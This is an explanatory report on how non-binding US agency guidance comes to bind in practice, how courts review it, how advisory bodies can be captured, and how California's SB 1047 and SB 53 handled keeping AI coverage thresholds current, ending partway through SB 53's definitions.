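# Can small advisory bodies keep binding AI guidance technically current without capture?

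## What guidance is, how it comes to bind, and what capture means

In American administrative law, guidance is an agency's public statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers, issued without the procedure required for a regulation. Agencies publish it as bulletins, memos, manuals, letters and lists of frequently asked questions, and officially it binds nobody outside the government. In practice, AI developers and public agencies in the United States base much of what they do on guidance and related documents, such as technical standards and the recommendations of expert panels. Small offices and advisory bodies write many of these documents. An advisory body is a panel, council or office whose formal job is to make recommendations, whatever effect they have.

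Legislatures turn to such bodies because AI changes faster than statutes do, and a small office can revise its guidance in months. But the people who understand the technology well enough to write the guidance often work for the companies it covers, or expect to. The officials who appoint them can also skew the guidance.

### Statutes, rules and guidance

Congress or a state legislature passes a statute by vote, and the president or governor signs it. Changing it requires another vote, which may come next session or never.

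A legislative rule is a regulation with the force of law that an agency issues under authority delegated by the legislature. Federal agencies follow the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and the states have their own versions. The usual procedure is called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anybody may send written comments. The agency then answers the important ones and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. An agency may skip the proposal when it finds "good cause", for instance in an emergency. Of 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025, GAO identified 128 that agencies issued without a proposal.

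The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from its notice requirement, so agencies can issue guidance without notice even when there is no emergency. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, gives the standard definitions. An agency uses an interpretive rule to advise the public how it interprets the law it administers, and a policy statement to advise the public how it proposes to use a discretionary power. Lawyers agree that policy statements are not binding. They disagree about whether interpretive rules are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021).

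The exemption may save less time than one would expect. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules from start to finish and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 401 days, but it counts from the published proposal and so leaves out the preparatory work. Guidance has no minimum period, yet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took twenty months to finalize its recommendations on updating AI-enabled medical devices, from the draft in April 2023 to the final version in December 2024, according to the cover dates of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). That is longer than Cato's median for a full regulation. The FDA is unusual in taking comments on drafts of its important guidance, as a 1997 statute requires,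 so other agencies could move faster, but they would still need time for drafting and consultation.

### Four ways in which non-binding text binds

In this report, a text is binding when departing from it has consequences. These may arise from law, contract, the loss of a legal defence or practical pressure. Departing from the same text may have no consequences of one kind but severe consequences of another.

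Guidance becomes binding most directly when Congress or the president orders an agency to follow it. The same 1997 statute told the FDA to make sure that its employees do not deviate from its guidance without justification and a supervisor's agreement, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In AI, the main example is the set of White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda on how federal agencies use AI systems, which the agencies must follow but companies need not.

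Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal effect by naming it in a law, rule or contract. For example, a public hospital might write the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into its contract with a software supplier. A supplier that neglected the framework would then be in breach. A 2019 presidential order meant to curb guidance denied it the force of law except where a law authorised it or a contract incorporated it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Guidance*. President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

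California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, does not fully incorporate outside standards. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. According to the summary that accompanies CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, these developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, which is a weaker duty than having to follow them.

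A safe harbour gives whoever follows a named text a legal defence or a presumption of having acted properly. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. They could show it by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A firm could ignore the framework, but would then have had to prove its care in some other way. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. Because the framework's legal weight in Colorado had come from the statute, the legislature could remove that weight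 without changing the framework.

Finally, guidance can bind because firms fear the regulator or need something from it, which is the hardest way to detect from the text alone. The best evidence is the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which draws on interviews with 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners across eight fields of regulation. Firms that urgently need a permit or other approval tend to do whatever the agency seems to want. Firms under constant inspection expect to break some rule eventually, so they build up goodwill in advance. Many firms now employ compliance officers, who have career reasons to keep the agency happy. Firms also take care not to attract accusations that would do them serious harm whatever the outcome.

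AI-enabled medical devices show how the need for approval can make nonbinding guidance hard to ignore. The FDA recommends that a maker submit a plan setting out the changes it intends to make to the device's software, how it will validate them and what effects it expects. If an approved plan covers a change, the maker can skip the new submission that the change might otherwise need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA labels its advice nonbinding, but it reviews each plan as part of the application to sell the device, according to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Because the agency that wrote the recommendations also decides whether a plan is good enough, few makers will want to risk departing far from them.

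Interviewees told Parrillo that firms were less likely to follow guidance in several fields, including the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work. This matters for AI because a company releasing an ordinary chatbot needs no federal licence and probably deals more with consumer-protection law than with anything resembling device approval.

Scholars disagree about what causes the pressure to follow guidance. The law professor Robert Anthony argued in 1992 that agencies often meant to coerce and hid it. Parrillo's interviews suggest instead that the pressure comes from the statutes. Where Congress has created permits, inspections and heavy penalties, firms will follow guidance whatever its writers intend. Parrillo found the interviewees by referral, and nearly half came from industry, so the study is better evidence of how the pressure arises than of how common it is.

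If Parrillo is right, a disclaimer changes little. Bank regulators have gone further than most with disclaimers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers the statistical models that banks use, promises that non-compliance will bring no supervisory criticism. But a footnote reserves the power to act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of those models, and a cautious bank will probably give the footnote more weight than the promise.

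### What legislatures gain and what they give up

The usual reasons for leaving a text to a small body are speed, expertise and cost. The cost argument rests more on common sense than on measurement. When GAO asked agencies in 2009 for the staff hours and contract costs behind their rules, they could supply little data. Expertise is the stronger reason in AI, because few legislators can judge whether a threshold in computing operations still identifies the most capable models. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions.

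But no elected official has to vote on the wording of guidance, and there is less public debate about it. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, found in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* (2021) that most guidance offers the public no chance to comment, that some agencies consult stakeholders of their own choosing, and that an agency may withdraw guidance without telling anyone. Courts often review guidance late, because judges may decline to hear a challenge until the agency has applied the guidance to someone. The people a regulation protects lose the most from this. A company notices when guidance burdens it, but patients or borrowers seldom take part in the individual proceedings where an agency decides to be lenient with a firm.

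Presidents have tried to take some of this back. Executive Order 14192 (2025) makes agencies offset the cost of new regulations, and OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) counts significant guidance that imposes costs as a regulatory action under that order. Such control gives an elected official a say again, but it takes away some of the speed that made guidance attractive.

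### Capture

A body is captured when outside influence repeatedly shifts its decisions away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it oversees or of another outside power. A single decision that favours a company does not establish capture, nor does one that helps both the company and the public. Evidence of capture therefore has to show a pattern and give some reason to think that the body would have decided differently without that influence.

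Money and jobs are the most obvious route to capture. A body may depend on fees or grants from the firms it writes about, or its staff may hope to work for them. Payrolls, funding agreements and later careers are fairly easy to document, but they establish only a motive. Stronger evidence of capture would be that members with a stake regularly voted differently from members without one, or that the body softened a draft after a funder objected and nobody had offered a new technical argument.

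A body can also depend on firms for what it knows. An agency short of resources has to take some things on trust, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter observed of the FDA. A panel that cannot test an AI model itself must likewise take some of the developer's claims on trust. An evaluator can assess this dependence by checking whether the body had its own access, equipment and staff, whether its text repeats a firm's submission, and whether its conclusions change once independent results arrive.

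Capture through a shared outlook is subtler, because nobody has to gain anything. Officials who deal daily with an industry come to see problems the way people in the industry do. Parrillo found that offices used to cooperating with industry, such as those that write rules, tend to be more flexible about guidance than enforcement offices. Evidence of a shared outlook would include such differences within a single agency, and positions that match the industry's even where no firm has lobbied. Agencies could rotate their staff to prevent it, but officials would then know less about the firms and might become more punitive.

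Political superiors are a different kind of outside power. The White House reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them. GAO followed 12 rules through this review in 2009, and 10 of them changed, about half in the regulatory text itself. The records did not always show who had asked for a change. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) applied the review to regulatory agencies that had historically been independent. The order defends presidential supervision as a way to make officials answerable to the public. That defence has some merit, since changing an agency's priorities is part of what voters elect a president to do. Supervision becomes capture when it steers a body away from the purpose the legislature gave it. Signs of that would be findings that change after review without new evidence, or the dismissal of members who reached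 unwelcome findings.

Industry participation does not by itself prove capture. In research that Yackee cites, businesses seem to submit the most influential comments on proposed rules, but commenters also give agencies technical facts they lacked. When a company's objection is correct, accepting it improves the text, and it would be odd to call that capture. A record of who asked for a change and why the body agreed helps outsiders tell persuasion from pressure. Even the FDA, which has the most developed procedure and is open about its drafts, lacks this record because it publishes no written response to comments on its guidance.

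### Currency, legitimacy and five questions

Technical currency is how closely a text matches the technology it governs, measured by the time between a relevant change and the revised text taking effect. Bank regulators issued their main guidance on models in April 2011 and replaced it in April 2026, with some supplements in between, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", more than three years after ChatGPT's release, though the regulators said they would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. No notice-and-comment requirement had held them back, so freedom from that procedure allows quick revision but doesn't ensure it.

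Legitimacy gives people reason to accept a text they would not have chosen. A text gains legitimacy when someone answerable to voters has authorised it, when the people it affects could argue about it in public, and when an independent judge can review it. Each of these takes time, so making guidance legitimate often conflicts with keeping it current.

For any particular office or panel, five questions bring out how it stands on both, and how exposed it is to capture:

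- Who can make the text binding? The body itself seldom can. A legislature, a president or a buyer usually supplies the force, and can take it away.
- How long does a revision take, counting from the change in the technology and not from the day the drafting began?
- Who staffs the body and who pays for it? The answer covers salaries and future employers, and also whether the staff can check what companies tell them.
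- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? Members whom an official can dismiss at will have reason to guess at that official's wishes.
- Who can challenge the result? A company with lawyers may manage it where the people the text should protect cannot, and even the company needs a court willing to look past the word "guidance" on the cover.

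## How courts treat guidance that works like a rule

If a court finds that a guidance document is really a legislative rule, it can vacate (cancel) the document because the agency never went through notice and comment. Few cases get that far, since judges often wait to review a document until the agency has used it against someone, and by then the agency may have replaced it.

### Issuing guidance

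The APA also exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from the 30-day wait before a regulation takes effect, so an office can start using new guidance on the day it finishes writing it. Agencies must still publish generally applicable policy statements and interpretations in the Federal Register and make their other guidance publicly available (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

Agencies use this freedom heavily. They had identified more than 73,000 guidance documents by September 2020, and the total rose by about 46 per cent in two years under President Biden, according to a Pacific Legal Foundation count in the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking*. The foundation campaigns against this use of guidance, and some of the rise may reflect better counting, since agencies had only recently begun to track these documents.

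The usual justification for the exemption is that the public gets its say later, since an agency that has announced only a tentative view must listen when a particular firm argues for doing something else. Parrillo (2018), in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, added the practical defence that notice and comment takes so much staff time that an agency forced to use it for everything would often state no general policy. Firms would then learn what officials wanted only from decisions in individual cases.

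### Getting a judge to hear the case

Courts review only final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and also determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Guidance usually meets the first condition, so the parties dispute the second. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to review Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on permits for coal mines. Even if mining companies felt pressure to follow the guidance, it had no legal effect because applicants and state officials could lawfully ignore it.

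The challenge must also be ripe, meaning that the questions are fit for a judge to decide and waiting would cause the challenger hardship. In *National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003), firms that run hotels and shops in national parks objected to the Park Service's published view that a statute on contract disputes did not cover their contracts. The Supreme Court ruled that their challenge was not ripe because it did not yet involve an actual dispute.

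Finally, the challenger needs standing, which requires an injury that the agency caused and that a court can remedy. A firm that the guidance covers can often show such an injury. People whom a regulation protects find it harder, because their injury depends on what firms do in response.

### Telling guidance from a rule

Judges use different tests for the two kinds of guidance. For interpretive rules, the leading case is *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993). A regulation required mine operators to report diagnosed lung disease, and the agency sent out letters stating which chest X-ray scores counted as a diagnosis. According to LexPlug's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration*, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the agency needed the letters to enforce the duty, whether it had published them in the Code of Federal Regulations, whether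 it had expressly invoked its power to make law, and whether the letters amended an earlier legislative rule. A yes to any of these questions would have made the letters legislative rules. The court upheld them because the regulation already contained the duty to report.

An agency that derives a specific number from a general rule, though, often goes beyond interpretation. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required dealers in dangerous animals to keep them in suitably strong enclosures, and an internal memo interpreted this as requiring a fence at least eight feet high. The appeals court in Chicago held that the eight-foot minimum could not be derived by interpreting the regulation. A minimum of seven and a half feet would have been just as faithful to the text. The department could set a figure, but only through notice and comment. AI guidance is likely to face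 the same problem wherever it turns a general duty of care into a specific score or threshold.

Judges ask whether a policy statement leaves officials free to decide differently. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), consumer groups challenged the FDA's "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a mould toxin, in corn. The agency described the level as a guide to when it might act. The D.C. Circuit found that the FDA had bound itself, because it had used mandatory wording and expected producers to obtain exceptions before exceeding the level, which would be unnecessary if the level were only a guide.

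*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) extended this reasoning to how officials use a document. The EPA had issued guidance telling state officials who write air-pollution permits how closely factories and power plants must monitor their emissions. Although the guidance ended with a standard disclaimer of legal force, the D.C. Circuit set it aside because the rest read like a series of orders. The court added that a document binds for practical purposes if officials treat it as controlling, base enforcement on it, or lead permit applicants to believe that their applications will fail unless they comply.

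That is hard to reconcile with *National Mining*, where practical pressure was not enough. Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the 2014 opinion before joining the Supreme Court, conceded that the inquiry was "quite difficult and confused". In practice, judges read the wording closely. Parrillo found only one appeals decision that clearly rested on rigid application alone, without mandatory language. Lawyers at the FDA and EPA now vet their drafts for words such as "must". Even an order to an agency's own staff can survive if it leaves them room for judgement, as a mine-safety instruction letter did in 2009, according to FindLaw's *National Mining Ass'n. v. Sec'y. of Labor, No. 08-14309* (2009).

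### The Education Department's letter

On 14 February 2025 the Education Department sent schools and universities a letter about Title VI, the federal ban on race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The letter told them they could not consider race in admissions, hiring, scholarships or any other part of campus life (Education Week, 2026). The department also condemned much teaching about race and said enforcement would begin in 14 days, but it stated that the letter did not have the force of law.

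A teachers' union and an association of sociologists sued eleven days later, and an Oregon school district joined them. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* (2025), Judge Stephanie Gallagher of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland suspended the letter on 24 April and vacated it on 14 August. She held that the teachers had standing, although the letter placed no formal duty on them, because schools afraid of losing federal money would predictably restrict what their teachers said.

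Gallagher gave the disclaimer no weight. Officials had already cited the letter as grounds for investigating 51 colleges, and the letter described some kinds of teaching as discrimination that nobody had previously thought Title VI covered. She asked why, if the department was only restating old duties, it needed a new complaints portal, twelve pages of answers to common questions, and new certificates of compliance from schools that had signed them the previous spring. She concluded that the letter was a legislative rule. The department had argued that a footnote with an email address for comments satisfied the APA, and it conceded that it had no record of how it had reached its decision.

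On the day in April when Gallagher suspended the letter, a federal judge in New Hampshire also blocked it, and one in Washington blocked the demand for certificates but not the letter itself.

Gallagher's remedy was narrower than the plaintiffs wanted. She cancelled the letter and the certificates but refused to bar the department from acting on the same view of the law in future, because courts review particular agency actions, not an agency's opinions. She said the department could lawfully have announced that it would prioritize fighting discrimination against all groups, including majorities, under existing law.

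The department appealed in October 2025 but dropped the appeal in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the merits, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. In a related suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, the department then promised not to rely on the letter or enforce its substance, while keeping its power to enforce Title VI (*Joint Motion to Dismiss the Complaint Without Prejudice*, 2026). In June the parties settled the plaintiffs' legal fees and asked Gallagher to vacate her fee award (*Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026), but her ruling on the letter stands.

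Schools had been subject to the letter for ten weeks before any judge suspended it. An office issuing AI guidance could get substantial compliance in that time, whatever a court later decided.

### Revising guidance

Agencies can change guidance as easily as they issue it. The Labor Department advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then announced the opposite in 2010 without taking comments. The D.C. Circuit had for years required notice and comment when an agency reversed a settled reading of its own regulation, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Court reasoned that because the APA does not require notice and comment when an agency first issues an interpretation, it does not require them when the agency changes it.

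Under the change-of-position doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency must still show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old one. Gallagher also ruled against the Education Department on this ground, holding that it had neither explained its change of position nor considered how schools had relied on the earlier one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Teachers v. U.S. Department of Education*.

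*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how much room the doctrine leaves agencies. The FDA had refused to let makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids sell their products because their scientific evidence was too weak. The companies argued that the agency's earlier guidance had led them to expect a lighter standard, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling, finding the refusals consistent enough with the guidance, which had never promised that weaker studies would do. It sent back a separate question, whether it mattered that the FDA had not reviewed the companies' marketing plans after calling such plans important. Because the Court found no change of position on the evidence, it did not need to settle how firmly the doctrine holds an agency to nonbinding guidance.

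The case shows that people who rely on guidance should not read firm promises into vague wording. An office that writes "we may accept other evidence" has promised very little. The case mostly helps the office, because it can tighten its expectations as a technology develops without having to defend every difference from an earlier text.

Guidance is even easier to withdraw than to revise. According to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026), the two departments withdrew documents on English learners, racial harassment and college admissions together. A new administration can withdraw technical guidance in the same way, even if the technology has not changed.

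### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Firms have more reason to follow an agency's reading of the law if judges are likely to adopt it. The Supreme Court has made judges less likely to do that, in two steps.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned a veteran's claim to back-dated disability benefits and the Department of Veterans Affairs' reading of its own regulation. Courts had generally deferred to such readings. The Supreme Court kept that practice but limited it. A judge may defer only if the regulation is still truly ambiguous after the judge has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgement. A reading that the agency adopts for convenience in a lawsuit does not qualify.

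In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the case under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since.

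*Loper Bright* weakened guidance less than it weakened regulations, because the Court had already decided in 2000 and 2001 that informal documents seldom earned *Chevron* deference. But courts prefer steady readings of a statute, so an office that revises its guidance to keep it current may make its reading less persuasive each time. Judges still defer to agencies on technical findings, however, so they will probably give more credit to an office's evidence that a test detects a hazard than to its opinion that a statute requires the test.

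### Why firms comply without a court order

Parrillo's interviews help explain why so few of these disputes reach a judge. The pressures described earlier (the need for approvals, constant inspection, compliance staff and fear of accusation) also discourage firms from suing. A firm that wants a licence has little to gain from suing the licensing office, and mostly wants to find out what the agency will accept. One interviewee compared bringing a lawyer to a meeting with the agency to "bringing a gun to a knife fight", according to Edward Rubin's 2022 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

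The pressure is strongest where several of these conditions combine, as they do for drug makers and banks. It is weak for most employers under workplace-safety law, for nonbank lenders and other nonbank financial firms under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and for polluters who have never sought a discharge permit. They rarely deal with their regulator, so they have no relationship to protect.

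A firm can escape the pressure if the agency grants it an exception, but officials often refuse. They may fear that competitors will complain of favouritism, or that one exception will lead to many more requests. Each request also takes time to assess, and a busy senior official may have to sign off. Parrillo regards these as honest reasons. He is troubled when an agency refuses exceptions simply because it is sure that its guidance is right, since a policy the agency won't reconsider should go through notice and comment.

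Parrillo's remedy is what he calls principled flexibility. When an agency allows a departure from its guidance, it publishes its reasons and applies the same exception to everyone in a similar position. ACUS, the federal body that commissioned the study, adopted this in 2017. It also recommended that agencies send appeals to someone other than the direct superior of the official who refused, train front-line staff in the difference between guidance and rules, and let trade associations or ombudsmen make requests so that no single firm has to expose itself. All of this costs money, so Parrillo would start with the guidance that firms are under most pressure to follow. He is less hopeful about guidance that relaxes a rule, since there is seldom anyone present to ask for stricter treatment.

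Interviews can't measure how often something happens, but Rubin finds them convincing when several people with decades of experience describe the same practice. Parrillo's sample leans towards insiders, though. Of the 100 interviewees who did not work for an agency, 58 had previously worked for one, and nearly half of all 135 were experts on either the EPA or the FDA. The interviews ended in July 2017, long before any office wrote guidance for developers of large AI models, so any conclusions about AI are inferences from other industries.

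In *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, the law professor Ming Hsu Chen objects that Parrillo explains compliance almost entirely by self-interest. She argues that schools thoroughly followed Education Department guidance on language and sexual harassment, although the office behind it hardly ever went to court. In her view, some organisations comply because they trust the regulator or believe the guidance is right. If she is correct, an office with no powers could have real influence, provided people respected its judgement.

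### California, Texas and New York

State law matters because several of the offices that write about AI are state offices, and some states allow their agencies less freedom than the APA allows federal agencies.

California is the strictest of the three. Its Government Code forbids a state agency to issue or use any guideline, bulletin, manual or other general standard that amounts to a regulation unless the agency has adopted it as one. Lawyers call documents that break this rule underground regulations. The definition of a regulation includes any general standard that interprets the law the agency administers, so California has no broad exemption for interpretive rules. An agency may, however, restate the only legally tenable reading of a statute. Anyone can petition the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews regulations, for an opinion on whether a document is an underground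 regulation.

A successful challenge to guidance may change little. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court voided a labour agency's written policy on overtime for crews serving offshore oil platforms. The court then interpreted the underlying wage orders itself and found that they covered the crews anyway.

Texas defines a rule as an agency statement of general applicability that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The definition excludes statements about internal management that do not affect private rights, and the courts also exclude advice that has no legal effect of its own. In *El Paso Hospital District v. Texas Health and Human Services Commission* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the commission's cut-off date for the claims data behind hospital payment rates because the commission had never adopted the date as a rule.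 Texas also makes it easier to sue by letting people whose legal rights a rule threatens ask a court to declare it invalid without first asking the agency.

New York is closer to the federal position. Its administrative procedure act excludes from the definition of a rule interpretive and policy statements that have no legal effect in themselves and only explain. Agencies must publish a list of the guidance they rely on. To decide whether guidance is a rule, the courts look for a fixed principle that officials apply without regard to individual circumstances. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the Labor Department recovered overpaid unemployment benefits by withholding half of each later payment, whatever the claimant's situation. New York's highest court held that this policy was a rule and was invalid because the department had not followed the required procedure.

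### An invented example

Suppose Congress requires AI developers to take "reasonable precautions" against serious harm before releasing a model, and gives a small federal office the power to make rules and seek fines. The office publishes a short document about Test A, which measures how much a model will help someone write malicious software, and then changes the document or how it uses the document.

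1. The office writes that developers "should" run Test A before release, that other methods may serve as well, and that it will judge each case on its facts. Its staff do as it says. This is a policy statement, and a developer who sued would probably fail on finality, as the coal companies did.

2. The office adds that, as it reads the statute, "reasonable precautions" include some testing for malicious use. This is an interpretive rule. The duty comes from the statute, so the office could bring the same case without the document. A judge would still decide independently whether the reading was right.

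3. The office now writes that developers "must" run Test A and score below 5 per cent. Neither the figure nor the choice of test follows from the words "reasonable precautions", any more than eight feet followed from a duty to build strong enclosures. The document has become an unlawful rule, and a disclaimer on the cover is unlikely to save it.

4. The office's lawyers restore "should" and delete the figure. But staff open an investigation of every developer that skipped Test A, cite the document in their letters and reject every substitute without examining it. Under *Community Nutrition* and *Appalachian Power* this is as unlawful as writing "must", though much harder to prove. A developer would need the letters, a run of similar refusals, and ideally an internal instruction to staff.

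5. The office stops investigating and promises to take no action against any developer whose model passes. Developers are content. The people at risk from the models could still challenge the promise, as the consumer groups challenged the aflatoxin level, if it left staff no freedom to act against a model that passed the test and was plainly dangerous.

In California, a state office would already risk issuing an underground regulation by publishing the interpretation in the second step. In New York, the outcome would depend mainly on whether staff took a developer's circumstances into account.

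The federal office could make its use of Test A lawful again by seriously considering substitutes and publishing its reasons, or by adopting the test through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Rulemaking would let it require Test A. But if developers then learned to train their models to pass, the office would normally need another rulemaking to replace the test, whereas it could change a recommendation in an afternoon.

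## California's Department of Technology and its yearly advice on who the law covers

Much of SB 53's effect depends on who counts as a large frontier developer. The Department of Technology's yearly advice to the Legislature, first due by 1 January 2027, covers that definition and two related ones. The department, which usually approves and oversees the state government's computer projects, cannot change a definition itself. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both SB 53 and its broader predecessor, SB 1047. Between March 2024 and September 2025, the two bills went through four designs for keeping their requirements current, and the earlier designs were stronger.

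### How a power became a recommendation

The first design, in the March 2024 version of the bill, would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the department to issue guidance, standards and best practices for developers of the largest models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to incorporate all "covered guidance", which meant guidance from the Division and NIST, industry best practices, and the standards of private standards bodies. The bill would therefore have bound developers to guidance that had not yet been written. Under California's rule against underground regulations, the Division would probably have had to adopt its guidance as formal regulations, unless the bill exempted it.

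That version also had a way to keep its scope current without revision. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model that should perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much computation in 2024. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The committee's staff shared the first worry and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer.

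The department would also have set up a public computing cluster and could have accepted private donations for it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, warned that these donations would probably come from the companies the bill regulated and could lead to capture.

In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to move the Division out of the department and into its parent body, the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the committee's amendments as clarifying and strengthening the bill. From 2027 the Division could have updated the computing threshold by regulation and charged developers fees to cover its costs. The bill no longer included the benchmark test. To be covered, a model also had to cost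 more than $100 million to train. Only the Legislature could change that minimum, so the Division could not have extended the law to small companies.

In July the AI developer Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the Division, and the final bill did so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue new thresholds every year, along with auditing rules and safety guidance. The board, now enlarged to nine members and independent of the Department of Technology, would have had to approve all of these before they took effect.

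| Seats | Required background | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
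| 2 | Academic expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | None specified | Senate Rules Committee |

No member could hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, either when appointed or during the term. Because the bill covered so few companies, the industry seat could still have gone to someone from a smaller firm. The ban did not cover a member's next job. Members also had to refuse instructions from anyone, but whoever had appointed them could dismiss them at will, so the governor could have removed five of the nine.

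Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the size test, which he thought could give the public false confidence when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". The bill provided for yearly revision, but the agency could only change the number of operations, not replace computing power with another measure, so revision would not have met his main objection.

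Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended that legislators allow for changes to the metrics as well as the figures. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator weigh other criteria and lets a scientific panel flag risky models below the computing threshold.

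Wiener drew on the group's report when he expanded SB 53 the next month, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Drafts from that summer would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Attorney General also enforces the law, so one office would have decided both who was covered and whom to sue. Companies could normally have commented on each change, and the state's Office of Administrative Law would have reviewed it.

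Wiener gave up this third design shortly before the final votes, in amendments dated 5 September 2025 that replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's yearly report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The opponents were mostly trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

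The committee did not say who had asked to remove the Attorney General's power, or cite any technical argument against it, so the change looks more like bargaining than like experts correcting a mistake. Still, the result is defensible because elected legislators now decide who has legal duties. New York instead gave an office the power to make rules. In 2024 the trade associations had complained that an ageing threshold would force California to keep amending its law. Under the design that satisfied some of their later objections, the threshold can be changed only by amending the law.

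### What the department must review

Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's page for the review, covers three definitions and gives the department an aim for each:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition should capture models at the frontier of AI development.
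- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. The definition should capture developers who are themselves at the frontier.
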